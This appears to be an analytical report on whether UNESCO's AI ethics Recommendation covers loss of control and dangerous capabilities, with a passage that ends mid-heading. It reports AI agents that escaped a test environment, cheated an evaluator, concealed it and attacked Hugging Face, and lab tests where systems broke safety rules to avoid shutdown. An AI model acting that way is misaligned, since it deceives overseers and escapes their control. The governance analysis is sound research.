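# Can UNESCO's AI ethics framework address frontier and catastrophic AI risk?

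## What is UNESCO's AI ethics framework, and what are frontier and catastrophic AI risks?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a voluntary international text on how governments, companies and other organisations should develop and use AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, adopted it on 23 November 2021, and the printed edition followed in 2022. It is based on human rights, fairness, inclusion and environmental sustainability. Since its adoption, much of the debate about AI has turned to more severe dangers. The most capable models could help someone carry out an attack with mass casualties, or people could lose control of autonomous systems. Whether the Recommendation can help against these dangers depends partly on its wording and partly on how much a voluntary text can achieve.

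### The Recommendation

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its constitution tasks it with promoting peace through cooperation between nations in those fields. In November 2019 its General Conference, the assembly of all member states, instructed the Director-General to prepare an international standard on AI ethics. According to UNESCO's brochure on the standard, 193 states adopted it by acclamation two years later.

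The Recommendation is soft law, meaning an agreed international text that states are encouraged to follow but are not legally bound by. Before the numbered paragraphs, UNESCO (2021) recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. The Recommendation is addressed mainly to states (paragraph 4) because they both use AI and write the rules for everyone else. It also provides ethical guidance for "AI actors", a term for anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from research to dismantling. These include companies, universities, engineers and even end-users. Most provisions use "should", and some use "must" or "shall", but the voluntary clause applies to them all.

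The text has 141 numbered paragraphs. Its values are ideals, its principles explain them in more detail, and its policy areas turn them into advice for governments.

| Layer | Paragraphs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionate use that does no harm; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency, including explanations of decisions; responsibility for outcomes; public understanding of AI; adaptive governance with many stakeholders |
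| Eleven policy areas | 50–130 | Ethical impact assessment; ethical governance; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

Human oversight, the principle most relevant to control, means that people keep final decisions and legal responsibility for what AI systems do. UNESCO's Recommendation recognises that its values and principles can conflict. Paragraph 11 leaves such conflicts to be assessed case by case, within the limits of proportionality and human rights, so there is no fixed ranking in which, for example, safety always comes before access. The Recommendation does not define AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology (paragraph 2). It broadly describes AI systems as systems that process information in a way that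 resembles intelligent behaviour.

UNESCO has since published two tools for applying the Recommendation. The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI systems, about one system's effects on rights, society and the environment. The *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a method for assessing how well a country's laws and institutions can apply the Recommendation. It results in a country report. Cambodia, for example, had no finalised national AI strategy, according to the summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

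### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, for example, drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about medicine. Many specialists call large, broadly trained models of this kind foundation models. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, contrasts them with task-specific AI, which does one job in one domain, such as sorting job applications.

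A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The label is relative, so OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the company released it in March 2023 but is not one today. Few organisations build frontier models. The UN Scientific Panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that most countries lack the expertise even to assess them. This affects the Recommendation's reach, because the United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation was adopted (Kaushik, 2021, *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*). China was a member and joined in adopting it.

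These models have some dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if someone used or misdirected them. One example is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks. The same skill helps defenders repair those weaknesses, so an ability can count as dangerous even if nobody built it for a bad purpose. Developers try to manage the problem with capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. According to the UN Scientific Panel, leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed thresholds the developers set themselves.

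Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. The Panel reports that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Its frequency is harder to study because leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

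Misalignment becomes a control problem when a system can act autonomously. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that, in the Panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they cannot reliably direct it, limit what it does or stop it. An AI agent (a system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal) would meet that definition if it had copied itself to computers that its operators could not reach. The word "reliably" is important in this definition. People stopped the agents that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, but the Panel says this success gives no assurance about more capable agents. The Panel also does not predict a severe loss of control.

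Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or lasting human disempowerment. One example would be a pandemic caused by a pathogen that a small group engineered with an AI model's help. In The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Few technologies come with such a guarantee, and his statement does not include a probability. Still, this uncertainty is reason enough for governments to ask what they would do if the reassuring guesses turned out wrong.

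Biased hiring software does serious harm of a different kind. If an employer's program scores women's applications lower than men's, the women it rejects may lose income and years of their careers, and a great many women could be affected if many employers buy the same product. But someone can notice the pattern, and the employer can then withdraw the program, re-examine the rejected applications and pay compensation. The supplier can learn from the failure and build a better version. Societies manage many technologies by correcting mistakes after they happen, but this method fails when the first mistake kills people on a vast scale or removes their power to correct it.

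The line between catastrophic and recoverable harm therefore depends on scale and on whether the harm can be repaired, not on moral seriousness. The line is also blurred, because harm that is irreparable for its victims may be recoverable for society. A cyberattack that closed a region's hospitals for a week would kill people, but the society around them would recover. Rules for harm of that size can rely partly on investigation and redress afterwards, while rules for catastrophic harm have to prevent it.

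### A text from before the chatbots

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Some of the text's examples reflect when it was written. Paragraph 95, on language, mentions automated translation and voice assistants, and paragraph 125 lists chatbots with toy robots and companion robots.

More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN Scientific Panel. Dickinson (2026) writes in *AI explained* that a few years ago AI could answer questions or generate text, and that today it writes computer code, helps scientists discover medicines and increasingly acts on its own with little supervision. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need, has doubled every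 four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows about 11-fold to 64-fold in two years, the time UNESCO took to produce the Recommendation. The figure is quite a good measure of how quickly a negotiated text can fall behind, but it is a poor guide to AI's general ability, because it applies to one kind of task and the Panel lists continuing weaknesses in reliability and in complex projects with many steps.

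Age alone does not disqualify the Recommendation, however, because a broad term can cover a technology that its drafters never saw. The drafters plainly hoped for this, since paragraph 1 refers to AI's "known and unknown impacts" and paragraph 47 calls for measures that take account of shifts in technology. But an older text can hardly contain detailed instructions about a newer technology. Delegates in 2021 could agree that AI should be safe, but they were in no position to settle what level of hacking ability in a model should stop a company from releasing it.

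### Three tests, and an easy case

Any claim that the Recommendation deals with a particular danger should be tested with three questions: whether it covers the danger, whether it prescribes a response, and whether anyone is obliged to follow that response. A prescribed response is worth less if everyone is free to ignore it.

1. Does the text reach the risk? Its words must cover the danger, either by name or through a general term that a fair reader would apply to it.
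2. Does it tell anyone what to do? A useful instruction identifies who should act, and it is specific enough for an outsider to check whether they have.
3. Can anyone make them do it? That takes a body, national or international, with the power to order, penalise or stop.

UNESCO's framework clearly covers the biased hiring program, which is the sort of problem it was written to address. Under paragraph 29, AI actors should make all reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory or biased outcomes, and people should have an effective remedy against such outcomes. Paragraph 66 covers stereotyping in data and results, paragraph 90 covers gender bias, and paragraph 62 lists employment among the uses that are sensitive for human rights.

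The instructions are also fairly concrete. If a system could put human rights at risk, AI actors should test it broadly before it goes on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary (paragraph 51). A job applicant should be told that an algorithm informed the decision, be able to get the reasons, and be able to put her case to a staff member who can correct it (paragraph 38). Governments should make sure that someone investigates and redresses the harm (paragraph 55). If a ministry buys such a program to recruit civil servants, independent authorities should monitor its social and economic effects (paragraph 62). An outsider could check most of this, including whether the company has someone who can overturn the program's decision.

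Other parts are less specific. The text gives no figure for how large a gap between men's and women's scores counts as bias. Kaushik complained within weeks of the adoption that the "appropriate measures" for monitoring in paragraph 52 needed explanation before anyone could apply them. The ethical impact assessment supplies some of the missing detail. Its form lists human resource management as one of the uses, and its fairness section covers data quality and preventing discriminatory bias.

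Even this otherwise easy case becomes difficult when it comes to enforcement. No provision gives UNESCO the power to hear the applicant's complaint, inspect the program or fine the company that sells it. Paragraph 131 leaves monitoring to the states, with UNESCO contributing methods, research and training. The applicant may still have a strong claim, because laws against employment discrimination long predate automated hiring. The preamble refers to the Discrimination (Employment and Occupation) Convention of 1958 and to the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. Both bind the states that have ratified them, and many countries have corresponding statutes and courts. A judge who ordered the employer to stop using the program would be relying on that body of law, though UNESCO's advice may have influenced how a legislature updated it.

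The Recommendation relies on others for enforcement even with the risks it mainly addresses, so it would be unfair to count this against it only when the risk is catastrophic. The more important difference is how much existing law and legal expertise a government can build on. A government that follows UNESCO's advice on hiring can draw on decades of discrimination law and on judges who know how to apply it, but to act on a model with dangerous capabilities, it has to find or create a comparable base.

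## Does the Recommendation cover loss of human control?

None of the Recommendation's four values and ten principles mentions loss of control. The oversight principle comes closest, and a few other paragraphs are broad enough to cover at least the consequences of a system that people can no longer stop. How far these passages apply depends on what the drafters meant by control, and two drafts from 2020 give some evidence of what they meant.

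### Harm, decisions and responsibility

Under paragraph 14, the broadest relevant provision, no human being or community should be "harmed or subordinated", whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally, at any stage of an AI system's life. People who had lost control of their own affairs to AI systems would be politically subordinated in any ordinary sense, so the paragraph covers lasting human disempowerment. Because it does not specify who or what causes the harm, it applies equally to a government that dominates people with AI and to a system that acts against everyone's wishes. The same omission weakens it as an instruction, because no one in particular is required to act.

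Paragraph 24 has similar strengths and weaknesses. Under this paragraph, AI processes should not undermine people's safety or their "freedom and autonomous decision-making", or threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. Human extinction would end that coexistence. But the paragraph belongs to the value of peaceful and just societies and also warns against turning groups against each other, so the drafters probably had social conflict in mind. The wording could reasonably be read to cover both social conflict and extinction.

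Paragraph 2(c) warns that in the long term AI could challenge humans' "special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for autonomy, worth and dignity. This concern is mainly about how people will see themselves once machines can do what only people used to do. They could lose that special sense even if people kept full control of every machine.

The other relevant paragraphs deal with decisions and responsibility:

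- Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" where people understand a decision to have irreversible or hardly reversible effects, or where it may involve life and death.
- Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that someone can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company.
- Paragraph 36 accepts that people may rely on AI because it works well, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans".
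- Under paragraph 68, states should introduce liability rules where necessary and should not give AI systems legal personality. An AI system could therefore not owe damages or be sued in its own name.

### What changed after the 2020 drafts

UNESCO's expert group considered catastrophic harm. Paragraph 40 of UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (May 2020) called for continuous support for research into the safety risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". The group then held a consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020) contains neither phrase. The drafts don't explain the removal, so it isn't evidence that someone objected to the idea of catastrophe. An editor might have cut "long-term AI" just because the phrase is obscure.

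Other changes brought the text closer to the problem of control.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Risks of "long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms" | "potential safety and security risks" | As in September, with businesses also supporting the research |
| Subordination of people | No mention | No mention | Nobody should be "harmed or subordinated" |
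| Final human determination | No such clause | Life-and-death decisions | Life-and-death decisions and those with irreversible effects |
| Reliance on AI | People may "have to share control" | People may "have to rely on" AI | People may "choose to rely on" AI |
| What someone must answer for | "decisions and behaviour" of AI systems | "outcomes and behaviour" | "outcomes and the functioning" |
| Harms to investigate | Harms "to users" | Harms "to users" | All harms "caused through AI systems" |

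The changes on reliance consistently shift control from AI systems, which could hold a share of it in the May 2020 text, to people, who hold all of it in the adopted text and can choose to lend some out. The change from "behaviour" to "functioning" fits this shift, because we usually say that machines function and that people or animals behave. The adopted wording has a clear moral advantage, since it stops developers from avoiding responsibility by blaming their products. But the May 2020 wording was arguably a more realistic description of the AI agents of 2026.

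### The main difficulty

The problem with relying on the oversight provisions can be set out in five steps.

1. In the Recommendation, people hold control and may lend some of it to an AI system for a limited purpose.
2. The oversight provisions therefore regulate who decides and who answers for the result.
3. Such rules keep events under control only if the system does what the decision-maker decided.
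4. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably make the system do so.
5. A company can therefore comply with the oversight provisions and still lose control of its system.

A bank could do what paragraphs 35 and 36 ask and still lose control of an AI agent. Its board might allow the agent to move money between the bank's own accounts, and name a director who will answer for any losses. This would satisfy both paragraphs, because people decided to cede control for a limited purpose and a court would know whom to hold responsible. But the agent could still begin to send money elsewhere, and restore its own access whenever staff revoked it.

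Specialists in AI agents treat human oversight and the ability to interrupt a system as separate matters. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists "Interruptibility" and "Human Oversight" as different principles. A supervisor may have no means of interrupting the system she watches, and even a system with a reliable off switch may have nobody assigned to use it. UNESCO's oversight principle covers the supervisor and her responsibility but does not mention a means of interrupting the system.

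The third step is the easiest to challenge, because rules about responsibility also influence what people do in advance. A director who expects to be held responsible for the losses has a good reason to demand a working off switch before she approves the agent. Liability prevents accidents in other industries similarly, so even a text that dealt only with responsibility would offer some protection. But this incentive works only if the director foresees the failure, and it weakens once the possible loss far exceeds what the bank could pay.

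### Does a duty to decide imply a duty to keep systems stoppable?

A defender of the Recommendation could reply that paragraph 26 already contains the missing requirement. If final human determination should apply to irreversible decisions, a human decision has to be the one that takes effect. When operators order a system to stop and it continues, they have not made the final determination. Complying with paragraph 26 therefore means not building or using a system that people cannot stop, at least where it could do irreversible harm.

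Other provisions support this reading. Paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment and preventive measures where harm is possible. Under paragraph 27, AI actors should prevent and eliminate safety risks throughout a system's life. Paragraph 1 offers societies a basis to "accept or reject" AI technologies, so deciding not to build something is clearly an option. The drafting history also supports this reading. In September 2020, the clause in paragraph 26 covered only life and death, and the drafters later extended it to irreversible effects.

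The reading is persuasive, but it has several limits. Paragraph 26 applies to decisions that people *understand* to have irreversible effects. A developer who starts a routine test does not normally think of it as irreversible, even if the test later goes badly wrong. Agents also work through long series of small steps. Each step might look harmless and reversible, and the damage might come only from their combination. There would then be no obvious moment for a human to make the final decision.

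The implied duty also lacks a standard. A useful rule would specify how quickly a system must stop, whether it must do so even when stopping conflicts with its objectives, and who checks that it does. Such a rule would fit best in paragraph 64, which calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety" but leaves states and international organisations to write them.

It is also unclear how strict the duty is. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. If paragraph 26 requires such a guarantee, developers should keep their agents out of irreversible decisions. If it requires only reasonable efforts, every large developer would probably claim to comply already. Paragraph 11 takes a case-by-case approach and does not settle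 which standard applies.

Readers of the Recommendation have to infer from paragraph 26 that AI must remain under human control. In September 2026, 22 countries stated this rule directly, declaring that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises a real case from May to July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models for their ability to attack computer systems. No human directed the individual steps. The agents got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal the cheating, and broke into some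 of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Buie-Moltz (2026) explains in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Hugging Face became a target because it hosted data related to the test. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, gives the dates in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. The models first tried to leave their test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July through tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period that investigators examined.

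The incident is best described as a temporary loss of control by the operator, with limited damage. During the attack, OpenAI could not direct or constrain the agents because it had not noticed their escape, but people at another company stopped them. The Panel describes the incident as a warning about one possible route to something worse.

### What the Scientific Panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September 2026. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions combined: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. He said researchers had long warned about this combination and that it had now occurred in a real system outside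 the laboratory.

Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage in which the Panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but one that pursues the wrong goal may become more dangerous as it gets better at planning. The Panel treats the Hugging Face incident as misalignment because the agents pursued a goal their developers had not given them, which was to cheat on the evaluation.

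The Panel found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed. Its immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that agents trained by current methods may develop their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Safeguards designed today might then fail against agents that understand them well enough to plan around them.

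The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but makes no recommendations, in keeping with its advisory role.

Of the three conditions, paragraph 36 concerns the environment, because people decide how much freedom to give a system. Capability needs separate treatment. UNESCO's oversight provisions contain almost nothing on misaligned goals. Under paragraph 26, for example, a method should be proportionate to "a given legitimate aim", which assumes that the aim belongs to the people who chose the method.

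Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the Panel's interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that technically the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They object to treating the agents' messages as evidence of intentions, since the messages only reflect what is plausible given the training data and the context. In their view, talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model, and corporate liability already gives governments sufficient grounds to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

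The Panel had anticipated some of this. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from deliberate corporate choices. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief does not use such words this way consistently, for example when it describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group. The Panel accepts that liability can encourage companies to prevent harm, but it sees difficult questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to cover.

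This dispute matters for UNESCO because Tucker and colleagues take a position close to the Recommendation's. If the real problem is that companies escape responsibility, then the Recommendation has its priorities right, since it always places responsibility on people and companies. For the events of July, Tucker and colleagues have a strong case. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep reaches the related conclusion that the risk came from the scope for autonomous action the model was given, not from the model itself.

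But OpenAI's responsibility for the agents did not give it the ability to stop them. Even if Tucker and colleagues are right about blame, developers still need a technical way to interrupt a system that works around its restrictions. Their remedy also suits this incident better than a catastrophic one, because no court could repair the harm from a catastrophe afterwards.

### Before, during and after the breach

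The Recommendation covers the whole life of a system from research onwards (paragraph 2(b)), so it applies to an internal test of an unreleased model. This gives it an advantage over the European Union's AI Act. The Act is binding law, but Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside its reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

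Under paragraph 25, OpenAI should have assessed whether its agents could harm outsiders and taken measures to prevent it. Under paragraph 27, it should have addressed the weaknesses in its test environment. Following these two provisions would have required better isolation, though neither defines adequate isolation. Paragraph 14 adds the general aim that nobody should come to harm, and paragraph 24 adds the aim of safety, but neither gives further instructions.

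Paragraph 36 is harder to apply because it can be read in two ways. OpenAI decided to cede some control in a limited context, a closed test. The agents then left that context, and nobody had decided that they could act against Hugging Face. OpenAI complied if paragraph 36 only concerns who decides to delegate, but not if it also requires that control stay within the limits people set. The second reading fits the words "in limited contexts" better, since those words would have little effect if an agent could simply leave the context. Paragraph 26's duty of final human determination probably did not apply at this stage, because there is no sign that anyone understood the test as a decision with irreversible effects.

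The drafters also seem not to have expected that a test could cause harm. The broad testing before release in paragraph 51 makes sense for hiring software, which cannot harm applicants until an employer uses it. But an agent that can break out of its test environment can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it, so the test also needs safeguards.

The most relevant provision while an incident is under way is paragraph 52, which says businesses should monitor every phase of a system's life, including how its algorithms function. OpenAI's monitoring fell well short of this, since it took five or six days after the attack ended to find evidence of the escape. It is less clear that a general duty to monitor would have helped. Küsters argues that monitoring AI models' written reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in the record of one run is much easier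 than raising an alarm in time across millions of runs.

Paragraph 26 depends on a person knowing that there is a decision to make. Once the agents were inside another company's systems, someone plainly had to decide to stop them, but the people responsible at OpenAI did not know this, and Hugging Face's staff made the decision instead. No provision on oversight or safety required OpenAI to have a tested way to stop its agents, or to warn other companies within a set time. Paragraphs 35 and 68 had no role at this point because knowing who is liable does not stop an attack.

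The Recommendation is most useful after the harm has happened. Under paragraph 35, responsibility must rest with a person or a legal entity, and OpenAI is an obvious candidate. Under paragraph 68, the agents should have no legal personality, so a company could not transfer its liability to them by claiming that they acted on their own account. These provisions answer Tucker and colleagues' worry about misplaced blame quite directly.

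States' duty to have harm investigated and redressed (paragraph 55) also applies here. The September 2020 wording referred to harms "to users", which was later changed to all harms "caused through AI systems". The change matters here because Hugging Face was a bystander, not a user of the models that attacked it, and would have had a weaker claim to attention under the earlier wording.

Paragraph 43 calls for audit and oversight mechanisms, and OpenAI underwent something similar. It promised a review with external advisors and a public technical report, although it initially gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reports that two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood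 Research worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. The investigators stated that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the report, but it also means the company under investigation could decide what to withhold.

### The result of the three tests

The Recommendation does fairly well on the first test, whether its text covers the risk. Paragraphs 14, 24, 25 and 27 cover the harm an uncontrolled system could do, and the life-cycle clause extends them to research and testing. The Recommendation covers the loss of control itself only by inference, through the argument that a final human decision must be effective.

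The second test is whether the Recommendation specifies what anyone should do, and the result depends on the stage. After an incident, states should ensure that someone investigates it, that the victim receives redress and that a legal person is accountable, all of which an outsider could check. Before an incident, developers should assess and prevent harm, but the text has no criteria for deciding when an agent is too hard to control. While an agent is out of control, the text includes little beyond a duty to monitor.

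On the third test, nobody could have used the Recommendation to make OpenAI do anything. Paragraphs 35 and 68 address states and would have bound the company only if a government had made them law. UNESCO had no power to inspect OpenAI, just as it had none to inspect the supplier of a hiring program. The outside investigators had access because OpenAI gave it to them.

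## Does it cover dangerous capabilities and deliberate misuse?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone's orders, but a criminal could do as much damage using a model with the same hacking skill. The Recommendation's emphasis on human responsibility suits deliberate misuse better than loss of control, because misuse involves a person who chose the harm and whom a court could punish. But punishment comes after an attack, and preventing one requires somebody to find out what a model can do before a criminal does, and then decide who may use it.

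### What the text contains on misuse

UNESCO's Recommendation touches on misuse in paragraph 2(c), which includes "dual use" in a long list of ethical issues. A dual-use technology, such as a model that can hack, can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The Recommendation does not define the term, and none of its eleven policy areas mentions weapons or cyberattacks. Paragraph 121 mentions disease outbreaks, but only as something AI could help contain.

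Paragraph 27, on safety and security, is more useful. It describes safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". A fair reader would count misuse, such as using a model to plan a poisoning, as a safety risk because the victims do not want the harm. The security half covers less of the problem, because a vulnerability to attack is a weakness in the AI system itself, such as a flaw that lets a thief copy the model. Fixing that flaw prevents theft but does not stop paying customers from misusing a dangerous model.

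The only means paragraph 27 mentions is better access to data, with privacy protected, so that developers can train and validate their models on good-quality data. This is sound advice for the hiring program, which will misjudge applicants if its developers trained it on unrepresentative records. It hardly helps with dangerous capabilities, because poor data isn't what makes a model good at hacking, and better data could well make it more dangerous.

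Under paragraph 55, states should strengthen their institutions and work with researchers and others to investigate, prevent and mitigate "any potentially malicious uses" of AI systems. This plainly covers a criminal who uses a model to help attack a hospital, so the Recommendation applies more easily to deliberate misuse than to loss of control. The instruction is weak, though, because a new police unit, a research grant or a ban on certain models would each count as following it. Companies appear only among the "other stakeholders", although a model's developer is usually the only one who can examine it before release.

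Paragraph 64 is the most promising provision. It calls on governments and multilateral organisations to lead in making AI safe and secure, and to write international standards with testable levels, so that others can objectively assess how far systems comply. An outsider could check a company against such a standard, which is not possible with paragraphs 27 and 55. Paragraph 56 adds a certification scheme for applying the standard, which should have different levels of audit and not place an excessive burden on small firms or researchers.

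But paragraph 64 sets no deadline for writing these standards and names no lead body, so every government and organisation can wait for the others. Governments have taken up a similar idea outside UNESCO. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, report that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. At the same summit, 16 companies committed to determining such thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves set the levels they applied to their new models in September 2026.

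### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example of a threshold policy. The version of April 2025 works roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI names a capability and describes how it could lead to severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.
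2. OpenAI describes in words what a model has to be able to do to reach each level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone.
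3. Testers measure the model, first with automated tests and then, if necessary, with experts who try to draw out its full ability. They use a version that rarely refuses, because a criminal might find a way around refusals.
4. Each level has a consequence. At High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it needs them during development as well, and it should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

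OpenAI doesn't apply its thresholds mechanically. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the test results with other evidence and recommends what to do. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Some judgement is unavoidable because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound. But judgement also makes it easier for a company to reach the answer it prefers. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The second objection was fair, since OpenAI itself expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

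### Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark for writing attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser into the computer running it, and went from an ordinary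 account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI nonetheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release, though it at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The evidence of Astra's capability is strong, because it includes a working attack on a real browser. The evidence about the safeguards is more mixed. In a test of unauthorised actions modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none, which is reassuring. To test for misuse, OpenAI checked whether people could trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and a determined criminal can try many times. OpenAI relies on further safeguards, such as software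 that screens conversations for abuse, to catch the rest.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding. The restart was consistent with OpenAI's framework if the safeguards the company had specified by then met a Critical standard, but OpenAI wrote that standard and decided whether it had met it.

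Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities, and that the model does not reach CB-2. Treating the model this way means that Anthropic does not have to prove that a beginner could make a nerve agent with Claude's help before it applies the safeguards. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than some less capable models that it places at CB-1, limiting access to biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. Presumably a model can come close enough to CB-2 to need extra precautions.

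OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry has almost the same definition as CB-1. Both concern a person with basic technical training and a known weapon, and both companies put novel threats one level higher. That two competitors already agree on much of the wording is encouraging for anyone drafting a standard under paragraph 64. They may still disagree about how much help is "meaningful" (OpenAI's word) or "significant". Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Neither definition would meet that requirement without an agreed test. Raman and colleagues also cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, which is close to the leading role that paragraph 64 gives to governments.

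### Should thresholds count discrimination and lost jobs?

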